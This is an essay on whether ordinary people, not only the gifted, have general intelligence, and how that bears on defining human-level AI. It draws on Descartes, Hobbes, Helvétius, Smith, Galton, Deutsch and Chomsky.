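# Do all humans have human-level intelligence, or only the most gifted?

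## What does it mean to say that all humans have human-level intelligence?

General intelligence is the capacity to learn, reason and solve new problems across many domains, and a mind can have more or less of it. The democratising thesis is the claim that ordinary people, not only the most able, have this capacity and therefore have human-level intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) defend this thesis in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, by arguing that a definition that excludes essentially all humans does not define general intelligence. They hold that children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, at different levels.

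Four researchers at the University of California San Diego, who work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science, start from a common informal definition that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They concede that no exact test exists and that any precise threshold would be arbitrary, but people still recognise clear cases. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they use two such cases: humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it although it calculates better than anyone. A proposed definition therefore has to count humans as generally intelligent. A definition that requires perfect knowledge or mastery of every subject would exclude them, because no individual has either. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, the four instead require breadth (abilities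 in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains).

Chen and colleagues wanted to settle a dispute about machines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with general intelligence at a human level, but definitions differ on what that level is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists some that use a typical human as the standard and others that use experts in each field. Researchers compare AI systems with one another, and sometimes with people, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chen and colleagues conclude that current large language models have general intelligence, but one can accept their point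 about definitions and dispute that conclusion.

The point about definitions assumes, as they state, that humans have general intelligence. Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous, identified this as the important step and doubted that Alan Turing, the computing pioneer whose support they claim, would have agreed. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. In their view, people define generality by what humans can do and then hold humans up as the model of it, which is circular. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest chess player in history but plays far worse than software a programmer can write without much difficulty. They argue that humans adapt superbly within the range of tasks that mattered to their evolution and poorly outside it.

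The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who defines general intelligence as whatever humans have, but not against a description of the capacity in other terms. *General intelligence*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, describes humans as able to learn an enormous variety of domains for which they have no specific instinct, and to do so far better than chimpanzees. For example, bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. This description could have turned out false, so it is not true by definition. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans can adapt to any task, but the democratising thesis requires only that they can learn "many domains".

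### A claim that looks true by definition

Whether all humans have human-level intelligence depends on what "human level" means. If it means whatever level humans have, the claim is empty, because nobody can fall below that level. Similarly, whether all Norwegians have "Norwegian height" depends on the definition. If it means the average height of Norwegians, about half of them fall short. If it means the whole range from the shortest to the tallest, nobody does. If it means the height of the tallest Norwegian, only one person in the country has it.

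In discussions of AI, "human-level intelligence" has often come to mean the level of the most gifted people. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a post on LessWrong, describes how this happens. Defining AGI as a system that can do anything a human can do on a computer requires genius, even though it sounds like it requires only normal ability, because Einstein was a human and the vast majority of people could not do what he did. People then call AGI a human-level milestone and say it is far away because machines don't meet a standard that almost no human meets either.

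Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of this kind. In Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggests training a model on what people knew up to about 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Less ambitious tests can also be hard. One reader of *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, another forum post, had a physics degree from a leading research university but was not at all confident of passing the test that the forecasting site Metaculus was to use to judge whether machines had matched humans. If "human-level" is used this way, the slogan is not a tautology, because these tests imply that most people fall below the human level and the slogan denies it.

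The thesis joins three claims:

- Ordinary people share a general capacity to learn, reason and solve new problems (the shared-capacity claim).
- The differences among ordinary people, however large, do not decide who has that capacity (the differences claim).
- Anyone who sets a threshold for human-level AI should set it by what ordinary people can do (the threshold claim).

The threshold claim is a recommendation about machines, and it does not follow from facts about people alone. If every ordinary person has general intelligence, a machine that equalled an ordinary person in the relevant respects would have it too. Whether we should then call the machine AGI depends on what the term is for. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The criticism has some force here, because general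 intelligence is a capacity, while many people use "AGI" to name a milestone.

Hassabis's position shows that one can accept that all humans share a general capacity without making a typical adult's performance the threshold for AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues report that he and Elon Musk answered the denial of human generality by insisting that human brains are extremely general. Every ordinary person has such a brain, so this comes close to the shared-capacity claim. Yet he told an audience at Google's I/O conference, as reported in VentureBeat's *At Google I/O, Sergey Brin makes surprise appearance*, that he would reserve the name AGI for what the human brain "as an architecture" can do. Einstein's brain had that architecture too, so what Einstein did counts towards the standard, and a machine that only equalled a typical adult would not meet it.

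A commenter on the LessWrong post reached a similar position by a different argument, reversing the post's title to say that a definition of AGI is bad if it includes most humans. The commenter argued that most humans cannot do the things that make humanity interesting, and that people had for years used "AGI" to mean something powerful enough to be dangerous. The original poster replied that "superintelligence" already means that. The two disagreed about how to use the word "AGI", not about what ordinary people can do, so no finding in psychology would have settled the dispute.

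One can also use ordinary people as the standard for machines without calling either generally intelligent. Yann LeCun, a co-author of the Goldfeder paper, has said that human intelligence is nowhere near general but that there may be such a thing as human-level AI. Yampolskiy (2020) uses the remark as an epigraph in *Human ≠ AGI*.

### What "a human" can do

The informal definition has a further difficulty. "Almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do" does not tell us which human. Take three people and three tasks, each of which needs years of practice:

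| | Prove a new theorem in number theory | Interpret between Mandarin and English | Find an engine fault by listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | no | no |
| Bo | no | yes | no |
| Carla | no | no | yes |

In the table, at least one person can do each task, but nobody can do all of them. So a machine that "can do what a human can do" might have to match only one person, whose row has a single yes, or it might have to do every task in the table.

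A standard based on a single row, meaning an actual person, can be either a typical individual or the best individual. Combining the best result from each column gives the composite human, an imaginary person who matches the best human on every task. Letting Ada, Bo and Carla work together, along with everyone else, makes the standard humanity as a whole.

The typical individual sets the lowest standard of these, and it can look absurdly low. Yampolskiy imagines a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people would fail too. Taking the median result for each task separately can also mislead. The median is "no" in all three columns, so a machine that could do none of the three tasks would match it on every one, despite doing worse than each of Ada, Bo and Carla.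 *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks, a standard that leaves out whatever each person does unusually well.

The best individual is hard to identify. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that cognitive ability has many dimensions and that there is no good overall measure for comparing them. In the table, three people tie. People who adopt this reading usually choose one field and an outstanding person in it, very often Einstein.

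The *Nature* argument applies most clearly to the composite human. *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* observes that if human-level intelligence means being best at everything, then no human has it. Yampolskiy explains that no one could acquire it, because a person can learn only a small share of all domains and people cannot simply transfer their skills directly to one another. He adds that an AI system could, at least in theory, combine all human abilities. It is therefore sensible to ask whether an AI system matches the composite human, as long as nobody calls that the level of a human. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rules out the composite human for this reason and uses a well-educated adult instead.

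Humanity as a whole is an even higher standard, because people divide up work, correct one another and pass on results. Yampolskiy thought that a machine combining all the skills of the AI systems of 2020 would outperform any single person on average across all problems, but perhaps not humanity "seen as a single agent". Genewein and colleagues use a group as the threshold for superintelligence, which they picture as reliably beating tens of thousands of coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years.

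The term AGI can refer to several levels of ability. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses "weak AGI" for a system at the average human level, "partial AGI" for one at expert level on most tasks, and "full AGI" for one that does roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or better. Two people who agree about every benchmark result may therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they define it differently.

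"Can do" is also ambiguous. A "no" in the table may mean that the person has never learned the task or that they never could. Another commenter on the LessWrong post noted that most people in the world do not know the rules of chess, yet we would expect a general intelligence to play a passable game. The commenter proposed comparing machines with a median person who has had a month's training in the task. This comparison is closer to the idea of a capacity, since general intelligence includes what someone can learn as well as what they already know, but it is much harder to apply because someone has to train the people.

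### Having a capacity and ranking high in it

Every adult in a country can be literate even though half of them read less well than the median reader. Being literate means reading at a certain level, regardless of how one ranks against other readers.

A person has the capacity if their level is at or above the threshold for it, regardless of anyone else's level. Their rank is the share of the population whose level is below theirs, which does not depend on the threshold. If everyone improves by the same amount, no one's rank changes. If the weaker half of the population moves abroad, those who remain drop in rank but are as capable as before.

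A standard based on rank therefore cannot include everybody. Some readers of *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* took the phrase to mean the median, while others took it to cover everything from about the tenth percentile up. The first standard excludes half of humanity and the second excludes a tenth, however able people become. The post also asked why passing the median should matter more than passing an IQ of 95 or 107, and received no good answer. Anyone who holds the democratising thesis therefore has to state the threshold in terms of what a person can learn or solve. Intelligence tests do not directly supply such a threshold, because an IQ score gives a person's standing relative to others. The g factor, the statistical factor behind the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, is also a measure of differences between people.

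Yampolskiy's own definition runs into this difficulty. He writes that an agent is general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. He then notes that only a tiny number of people can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics, and infers that some people are capable of greater generality than others. That inference is reasonable, and it allows for everyone to be general to some degree. But the definition makes each person's generality depend on the abilities of everyone else. If one person appeared who could learn something that nobody else could, everyone else would cease to be general, though nothing about them had changed.

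The strength of the differences claim depends on whether general intelligence is all-or-nothing. In *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, an exchange on the same forum, one participant answers that practically all humans have it. He or she argues that their minds contain the same general algorithm, limited by the brain's computing power and its restricted access to its own instincts, and that a being can be generally intelligent without being a scientific genius. If that is right, people can perform differently and still have the same general capacity. The other participant doubts that the property is binary and expects the underlying abilities to grow continuously. In that case, the differences claim holds only if all ordinary people are above the threshold. Chen and colleagues, who also treat general intelligence as a matter of degree, admit that nobody can say exactly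 where the threshold is. They can reply that cases far from the threshold are still clear, but we would need evidence about people to know whether all ordinary people are far from it.

Capacity and level may be less closely linked in other kinds of mind than in humans. *General intelligence* warns against treating them as the same thing just because humans are our only example, since we do not know that an ability that works on a very wide variety of problems must come with roughly human performance overall. A machine could have the capacity and still perform well below most people, or it could lack the capacity and far outperform them on many tasks, as a calculator does in arithmetic.

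## Who has held that intelligence is common to everyone, and on what grounds?

Long before psychologists tried to measure the capacity to reason, philosophers claimed that everybody has it. Some held only that every ordinary person has this capacity, while others made the stronger claim that people have it equally, which is much harder to defend.

### Good sense and the talking machine

Descartes begins *A Discourse on Method* (1637) by saying that good sense is the most evenly distributed thing among people, because even those who are hard to please in everything else rarely want more of it than they have. He thinks it unlikely that they are all mistaken, and concludes that the power to judge well and to tell truth from error is naturally equal in everyone. He says people's opinions differ because they think along different lines and attend to different things. Michel de Montaigne had already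 repeated the remark about contentment in his *Essays* as a common saying. Such contentment proves little, because it takes good judgement to notice that one's judgement is poor, so people could be content with very unequal shares.

Descartes also argues that reason is what makes us human and separates us from animals, so each individual must have all of it. He follows the common opinion of philosophers that members of a species differ in degree only in their "accidents", the properties a thing can lose without ceasing to be the kind of thing it is. Quick thought, a clear imagination and a ready memory are accidents, and he often wished he had as much of them as some other people. This is an early form of the differences claim, but it treats reason as all-or-nothing, so anyone who thinks general intelligence comes in degrees needs a different argument. Descartes did not expect everyone to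 use reason equally well, and he feared that most people could not safely imitate even his own attempt to discard his old opinions.

The fifth part of the book turns to machines. Suppose someone built a machine that looked like a human body and copied our actions as closely as possible. He thought two tests would still expose it:

- The machine might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it, but it could not arrange words in varied ways to answer whatever people said to it. He adds that people "of the lowest grade of intellect" can do this.
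- The machine might do many things as well as we do or better, but it would fail at others. Each of its actions would need its own arrangement of parts, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion.

The same tests separate people from animals. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words without showing that they understand them, while people born deaf and mute invent signs to express their thoughts. Doing some things better than we do doesn't show that an animal is intelligent, because a clock also measures time more exactly than any person. Chen and colleagues make the same point with a pocket calculator.

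Descartes's tests set the human level by what the least able speaker can do, not by gifts like his own in mathematics. Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 also uses conversation as the test. Descartes's prediction about machines now looks wrong. He assumed that a machine needs a separate mechanism for each action, but a computer can run any number of programs on the same parts, and large language models now give varied and fitting answers to what people say. His choice of threshold could still be right.

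Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), also argues that people's contentment with their own share of wisdom is a sign that the shares are equal. He adds that prudence "is but experience", which people gain equally if they apply themselves equally to the same things for the same time. He therefore finds people even more equal in mind than in bodily strength. But he sets aside science, the skill of reasoning from general rules, because very few people have it, and only in a few things. This removes the cases in which people seem to differ most. He also explains that nearly everyone thinks themselves wiser than most because they see their own wit close up and other people's from a distance. If so, they would be content with a share of any size, so their contentment is not a sign of equality.

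However, Hobbes's political argument requires only that nobody is so far above the rest as to be safe from them, which is much easier to believe than that all minds are equal. Hobbes argues that the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others, and that nobody is so much cleverer than others that they can claim a benefit others cannot claim too. People of roughly equal ability have equal hopes of getting what they want, so when two of them want the same thing and cannot share it, they become enemies. Without a common power to restrain them, they live in a state of war.

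### The philosopher and the street porter

If equal experience gives equal prudence, unequal experience might explain every difference between minds. The French philosopher Helvétius, in *De l'homme*, part of the *Oeuvres d'Helvetius*, draws that conclusion. He asks whether a person's talents and virtues come from "organisation", meaning physical constitution, or from instruction, and he answers that instruction produces them. His argument runs as follows:

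1. All our ideas come from the senses.
2. People's senses differ in sharpness, but this does not change the relations they perceive between things. Someone with weak eyesight can still see which of two trees is taller.
3. To understand something is to compare ideas, and we can break even the most difficult truth down into comparisons that anyone can make.
4. So all people with ordinary senses have an equal aptitude for understanding, and they end up unequal because they differ in their desire to learn and in the situations where chance places them.

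Helvétius also has a practical reason for his view. A teacher who thinks talent is innate can blame nature for ignorant pupils, whereas one who thinks pupils acquire their talents will take more trouble. That is a reason to want the theory to be true, or to act as though it were, but it isn't evidence for it. He says in a footnote that even a perfect education would not make everyone a genius, though it could make them people of good sense. Too much depends on chance, such as a word of praise that reaches a young painter at the right moment.

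Denis Diderot, who edited the *Encyclopédie*, wrote a long refutation of Helvétius in 1773 and 1774. He accepted that education does a great deal but denied that it does everything. His main objection was that Helvétius forgot the brain. Diderot compared the senses to witnesses and the brain to a judge who weighs their reports, so two people with equally good senses may still judge unequally well. He also compared human talents to the instincts of the various dogs in a hunting pack, which no training can exchange. *L'ego-philosophie à la manière de Diderot* (2012) focuses on this individuality and describes his view of a person as a unique sum of specific causes and irreducible peculiarities.

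Honoré Champion, which publishes a critical edition of *De l'homme*, considers Diderot's attack partly unfair because he was indignant at the idea of making a genius out of just anyone, and the footnote supports that view. But his objection about the brain refutes Helvétius's argument as it stands. Even if every step of a long proof is easy, people may differ in how many steps they can keep in mind, and nothing in Helvétius's premises rules this out. The objection doesn't refute the claim that everyone shares the capacity to judge, since people can all have that capacity and differ in skill.

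In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith says that a philosopher and a street porter differ by nature less than half as much as a mastiff and a greyhound. He says they were perhaps very much alike for the first six or eight years of their lives, when neither their parents nor their playmates could see any remarkable difference. Then they took up different occupations, and their talents grew apart until the philosopher was too vain to admit any resemblance. Smith concludes that differences in talent are often the effect of the division of labour more than its cause. If people could not trade, everyone would have to do the same work to stay alive and would have no occasion to develop such different talents.

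Smith offers no measurements, and parents and playmates are hardly careful observers. He is also more cautious than Helvétius, saying only that natural differences are much smaller than we think. Later in the book he says the same process generally makes workers who spend their lives on a few simple operations as ignorant as a human being can be, because they have no occasion to use their understanding. He wanted the state to support schools for this reason. If he is right, what an adult can do today may be a poor guide to what that adult could have learned.

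### Equality as an assumption to try out

Joseph Jacotot, a French teacher in exile, went further and claimed that all people have equal intelligence. He came to this view by accident after he began teaching in 1818 at Louvain, in what is now Belgium, where many of his students knew no French and he knew no Flemish. He found a bilingual edition of Fénelon's novel *Télémaque* and, through an interpreter, asked the students to learn the French from the translation, repeat what they had learned until they knew it, and read the rest. When he asked them to write in French about what they had read, they did far better than he had expected, although he had explained nothing to them. He went on to teach subjects he did not know himself, including painting and the piano.

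The episode shows that people can learn something as complex as a language without a teacher's explanations, as every child does with its first language. It does not establish the broader claim. Jacotot's students were at university and could already read and write well. They had a translation, a motive and a teacher who set them tasks, and Jacotot had no second class to compare them with.

The philosopher Jacques Rancière retold the story in *The Ignorant Schoolmaster* (1987), where he set out to see what people can do on the supposition that all intelligence is equal, rather than to prove that it is. A teacher who explains everything also teaches pupils that they cannot understand without explanation, and so produces the dependence that seems to justify the explaining. A teacher who assumes equality asks pupils to look for themselves, say what they see, and show where in the book they see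 it. Rancière also questions explaining one pupil's better work by greater intelligence, because if the better work is our only evidence of greater intelligence, the explanation just restates that the work is better.

That last point is fair against someone who has seen only one piece of work, but weaker when a person's results on one task predict their results on many others. Jacotot also blames a pupil's poor results on a lack of attention or will, so no result could count against his assumption of equal intelligence. This would be a serious fault in a theory, but it matters less in a rule for teachers. A teacher who assumes that a pupil can learn something will find out by trying if that is wrong, whereas a teacher who underestimates the pupil will probably never discover the mistake.

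Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Communist leader, wrote in his *Prison Notebooks* of 1929 to 1935 that everyone is a philosopher. He meant that everyone has a view of the world, which they take from their language, common sense and popular religion. He also argued that no work is purely physical, because even the most degrading job takes some thought. He concluded that all people are intellectuals, although society gives only some the function of intellectuals. He compared this to the way anyone may fry an egg or mend a jacket without being a cook or a tailor.

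Gramsci found common sense fragmentary and often contradictory, and he wanted ordinary people to examine it and make it coherent. He thought professional philosophers reason more rigorously than other people and know the history of the problems, but do not have a different kind of mind. He supports this by pointing to the thinking involved in ordinary work and speech, which is better evidence than people's satisfaction with themselves. It shows that everyone thinks, but not how far each person could develop that ability.

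### One mind in every society

The writers so far mostly compared people within Europe. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, had lived for years among peoples of the Amazon and the Malay Archipelago. In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), he wrote that people in small-scale societies, whom he called savages, seemed to him to need little more intelligence than apes to live as they did. Yet their skulls showed that each had a brain "very little inferior to that of a philosopher". Because natural selection favours only what is useful at the time, he thought it could not have produced so much unused capacity, and he inferred that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution.

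Darwin replied in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that these people did use their minds. They had invented weapons, tools, traps and boats, discovered how to make fire, and had language. Life in a small society demanded much more thought than Wallace supposed, so natural selection could favour an intelligent brain there. If Darwin is right, his answer to the puzzle supports the shared-capacity claim. People in every society had to learn, plan and invent to live, and the same abilities can later be used for geometry or philosophy. Wallace's own evidence is weaker, because skull size is a poor guide to what a person can learn.

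Adolf Bastian, a German ethnologist who had travelled the world as a ship's doctor, argued from customs and myths that human minds everywhere work in the same way, a doctrine called the "psychic unity of mankind". He found the same basic ideas in places far apart, and thought that all peoples share a small stock of elementary ideas, which each people develops differently according to its surroundings and history. Other scholars attributed the similarities to migration and borrowing.

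Franz Boas, who had worked under Bastian in Berlin and later led American anthropology, accepted the unity of the human mind but distrusted this way of proving it. In an 1896 essay, he pointed out that similar customs can have different causes. For example, some peoples wear masks to deceive spirits and others to commemorate the dead, so the shared custom does not show that they share an idea.

*The Mind of Primitive Man* (1911) makes a stronger case, because Boas looks closely at the evidence offered that some peoples have inferior minds. The traveller Gilbert Sproat had reported that people on the west coast of Vancouver Island soon tired when he asked them questions that needed thought or memory. Boas, who knew these communities, replied that Sproat had mistaken boredom for lack of ability. A traveller's questions seemed trivial to them, and they had to answer in a foreign language. When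 a subject interested them, Boas was often the first to tire. They also managed a complicated system of exchange without written records.

Boas's argument concerns whole peoples. Two peoples can have the same average ability and the same spread around it, even if individuals within each differ greatly. Psychic unity therefore rules out the idea that some societies lack general intelligence, but we can learn little from it about the gap between a typical person and a gifted one.

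### Galton's case for inborn differences

Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, thought that people differ enormously in ability and that the differences are largely inherited. He wrote in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that he had no patience with the idea that babies are born pretty much alike. With no mental tests available, he measured ability by reputation and counted about one man in 4,000 as eminent. He then looked for eminent men among the relatives of English judges from 1660 to 1865 and of eminent statesmen, commanders, writers, scientists and others. He found far more than one in 4,000, and found them more often among fathers, brothers and sons than among more distant relatives. He took this pattern as proof that ability is hereditary.

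The same pattern would appear if privilege were the cause. A judge's son inherits half of his father's genes, but he also grows up with his father's money, schooling, name and friends, while a distant cousin has less of all of these. Galton's family trees cannot separate the two explanations. Later researchers tried to do so by studying twins and adopted children. Measuring ability by reputation makes the problem worse, because reputation depends on opportunity as well as ability. Daughters inherited from the same parents as sons, but few women could appear among his eminent people because the law and the universities excluded them from most of the careers he counted.

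Galton tried to answer the objection. He argued that men of real ability rise despite obstacles, but his books of reference would not include those whom obstacles had stopped. He also argued that the United States gave more people an education than Britain did without producing more eminent men. His most ingenious argument compared the sons of eminent men with relatives whom popes and other high churchmen had adopted and promoted. These relatives had the same social advantages, and Galton thought that few of them achieved distinction. This is the right kind of comparison, but he admitted that he had not studied the Italian families with any special care.

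Galton also wanted to show how widely ability varies. In one year's mathematics examination at Cambridge, the best student gained more than 7,500 marks and the lowest in the honours list fewer than 300. Galton treated marks as amounts of ability, which would make the first student at least 25 times as able as the last. But the ratio depends on which questions the examiners choose. If they had added 10,000 marks for simple arithmetic that both students could do, the scores would have been about 17,500 and 10,300, a ratio of only 1.7. The examination ranked the students but could not show how far apart they were in general intelligence.

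Darwin wrote to Galton that *Hereditary Genius* had in one sense converted him, since he had always maintained that people, except fools, differ little in intellect and mainly in zeal and hard work. If Galton was even partly right, Helvétius and Jacotot were wrong to claim that all minds are equal. The view that intelligence is common to everyone is compatible with large inherited differences, but Galton's judgements about whole races conflict with psychic unity. He ranked Africans well below Europeans, relying largely on counts of famous men and on travellers' impressions, the kind of evidence that misled Sproat. He later coined the word "eugenics" for breeding people for ability.

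### Facts, working assumptions and politics

Galton's evidence bears only on the arguments that describe what human minds are like. Helvétius's argument is the easiest of these to refute, because a single inborn difference in aptitude between two people with ordinary senses would be enough. Smith's could survive many such differences, since he claimed only that they are smaller than they look. Descartes's observation that even the dullest people can put words together to express a thought is even harder to refute, because only widespread failure among ordinary people at everyday speech and reasoning would overturn it. It also supports the claim of shared capacity more directly than his reflections on contentment do.

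Rancière's argument is methodological. He recommends assuming that everyone is equally intelligent and seeing what people achieve when they adopt that assumption. Alongside his descriptive claim, Boas offers the rule that we should find out whether a person understood the question and had any reason to care about it before we blame a poor answer on low intelligence. Anyone who uses a test to compare people with each other or with machines can follow Boas's rule without believing that everyone is equally intelligent.

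Political arguments concern how people should treat one another. Hobbes makes the clearest one later in *Leviathan*. He says that even if nature has made people unequal, they must accept one another as equals, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. His conclusion does not depend on findings about intelligence. Gramsci's argument is also partly political, since he wanted workers to take part in intellectual life rather than leave it to a separate class. John Rawls based equal justice on a capacity that people can have in different degrees, so his argument does not require people to be equally intelligent either.

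## Can any person understand whatever another person can?

Helvétius thought that anyone could follow even the hardest truth once somebody had broken it down into simple comparisons. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that has an explanation. This is a form of universality, the claim that a mind can in principle understand anything that any other mind can, given enough time and memory. If universality holds for every ordinary person, then no idea requires a special kind of mind, and the shared-capacity claim is true in a very strong form.

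### Universal machines and universal explainers

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time. It follows a table of rules that specify what to write, which way to move along the tape and which state to enter next, based on its current state and the symbol it reads. In long addition, for example, the state could record whether there is a 1 to carry.

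A machine for adding numbers needs a different table of rules from a machine for sorting names. But Turing showed that one machine, the universal Turing machine, can do the work of all the others. Someone writes the other machine's table on its tape, next to the data. The universal machine then looks up the rule that the other machine would apply, applies it to the data, records the new state and repeats. Ordinary computers do much the same. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch says that his own computer differs from a universal machine only in that its memory is finite and it will eventually break down. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also follow the universal machine's steps.

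Deutsch's argument about people, which he spreads over several works, runs as follows:

1. Computation is universal. A universal computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical process as closely as we like, and thinking is a physical process in the brain.
2. The brain is itself a universal computer, so its hardware limits us only in speed and memory.
3. To understand something is to have an explanation of it. People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and this method works in every domain.
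4. Every ordinary person uses this method.
5. So any ordinary person can in principle understand whatever another can, and people differ only in speed, memory, knowledge and interest.

Few physicists would dispute that computers can simulate physical processes. It is also plausible that the brain's hardware is universal, but that doesn't guarantee that all people can understand the same things. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch guesses that one could program an ape with a human mind by rewiring its neurons, because even an ape's brain probably has enough memory. If so, an ape's brain is universal too, yet no ape understands quantum mechanics. What a mind can understand therefore depends on the program its brain is running, and some people's programs may let them understand things that others can't.

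The argument then depends on the claim that explanation works in every domain. Deutsch defends it against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who thinks that extraterrestrials might grasp ideas as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch answers that if the extraterrestrials are only faster or have more memory, we can add computers to our own brains. If they have a part of the brain that we lack, he argues, that part is also a computer, and we could build a device to do the same job. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he adds that believing in anything that no added hardware would let us understand is an appeal to the supernatural.

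This reply works for people with added hardware, but it does not show that they could have understood the idea without it. A law of nature could also be too complicated for an unaided human brain without being supernatural. Deutsch can still argue that ordinary people all have the same kind of brain, so nothing that one of them understands can require a part of the brain that the others lack.

Deutsch's best evidence that everyone forms explanations comes from childhood. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) considers someone who watches an elder make a fire by cutting a groove in a piece of wood and putting dry kindling in it. To copy this in a new place with different wood, the learner has to guess what each action is for. He thinks children learn language the same way, and could not do so without creative and critical thought. He even attributes the hundreds of thousands of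 years in which our ancestors invented almost nothing to societies that suppressed new ideas, rather than to inadequate brains. That explanation is speculative, but his point about copying is sound.

A mind that can explain a campfire may not be able to explain everything. Deutsch compares explanation to computation, where universality is all-or-nothing. Once a computer has a small set of basic operations, adding more makes it faster but does not let it compute anything new. He guesses that minds also become universal in one jump. However, in a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he writes that no brain on Earth is close to knowing how brains do what they do. Until someone finds out, nobody can check whether human explanation is all-or-nothing too.

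### What language proves

The linguist Noam Chomsky has made a related argument about an ability that is much easier to observe. Since the 1950s he has pointed out that every normal speaker can produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences they have never heard before. With 1,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, a speaker can make a billion sentences of the form "dogs chase cats" (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000), and hearing them all at one a second would take almost 32 years. There is also no longest sentence, because putting "Anna thinks that" in front of any sentence makes a longer one. A finite brain cannot store all of these, so speakers must know something like a set of rules for building them.

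This shows that ordinary people, whether they do well or badly at school, share at least one unbounded capacity. But a capacity can produce unlimited results within a limited range. A machine that prints even numbers can run forever without printing a 3. Rules for building sentences could likewise produce endless sentences and still be useless for physics.

Being able to state an idea is also different from understanding why it is true. A child can understand the claim that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to another cube. Following Andrew Wiles's proof of the general result, Fermat's last theorem, takes years of advanced study. Chomsky treats language as a special faculty, and he has long distinguished problems that human minds can solve from mysteries that may always be beyond them. He therefore accepts that the capacity for language is unbounded but rejects universality.

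The way children learn language supports Deutsch's view more than the number of sentences does. The psychologist Steven Pinker told Walker that children look for patterns in sounds but also try to work out why the people around them are making those noises, and use what a speaker probably means as a clue to the words. Deutsch remarked that the children were forming explanations, and Pinker agreed. So every child who learns to speak has explained a good deal about other people. However, evolution may have prepared children especially well for learning language, while it did not prepare anyone for number theory.

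### Twenty times slower

Suppose that people differ only in speed. If one person takes five years to master a subject, someone 20 times slower needs 100 years, which is longer than almost any life. Someone *k* times slower needs *k* × *t* years for work that takes the faster person *t* years. With 40 years for study, the slower person can master the same subject only if they are at most eight times slower. The next table shows how the time grows as the gap in speed widens, and how it changes if better teaching makes both people five times faster, cutting the faster person's time to one year.

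| Times slower | Years needed at first | Years needed with better teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 8 | 40 | 8 |
| 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 60 | 300 | 60 |

The factor of 20 is only an illustration, and psychologists would have to measure how much people's learning rates really differ. The calculation shows that someone who is "only slower" may die before they can understand an idea. It also shows how much depends on teaching. Einstein needed about eight years, from 1907 to 1915, to work out general relativity, but physics students can learn its main ideas in a few months' course because they don't have to discover them again.

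Teaching helps most where people differ in method. Someone who adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time needs 999,999 additions, while someone who notices that they form 500,000 pairs, each adding up to 1,000,001, needs one multiplication. The second person is much faster, but can explain the trick in about a minute, and then the first person can use it too.

Forgetting makes slow learning a bigger obstacle. Suppose a student learns 100 facts a month and forgets 5 percent of what she knows each month. Her knowledge grows until she forgets as much as she learns, at 2,000 facts. Another student forgets at the same rate but learns only five facts a month, so his knowledge stops growing at 100 facts. He will never master a subject that requires 1,000 facts at once, even if he lives for ever. Real forgetting is less regular, and revision slows it, but it may still limit how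 much a slow learner can know at once, as well as how quickly he learns it.

Notes and good theories remove much of this limit because they reduce how much a student has to remember. Deutsch points out in his earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality*, that nobody could memorise every observation of the planets, but many astronomers understand the planets' motions as fully as anyone does, because one theory covers all the observations. He therefore thinks one person might understand everything that people currently understand. He may underestimate how long it takes to learn the theories, since each has its own mathematics and can go wrong in its own ways.

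Working memory, the amount a person can keep in mind while thinking, looks more like a barrier, because more time doesn't enlarge it. "The key the tenant the landlord evicted lost was brass" follows the ordinary rules of English, but most people can't follow it when they hear it. On paper, they can work out that the landlord evicted the tenant, who lost the key, which was brass. Chomsky treats such failures as a limit on how people use their knowledge of language, not a gap in that knowledge.

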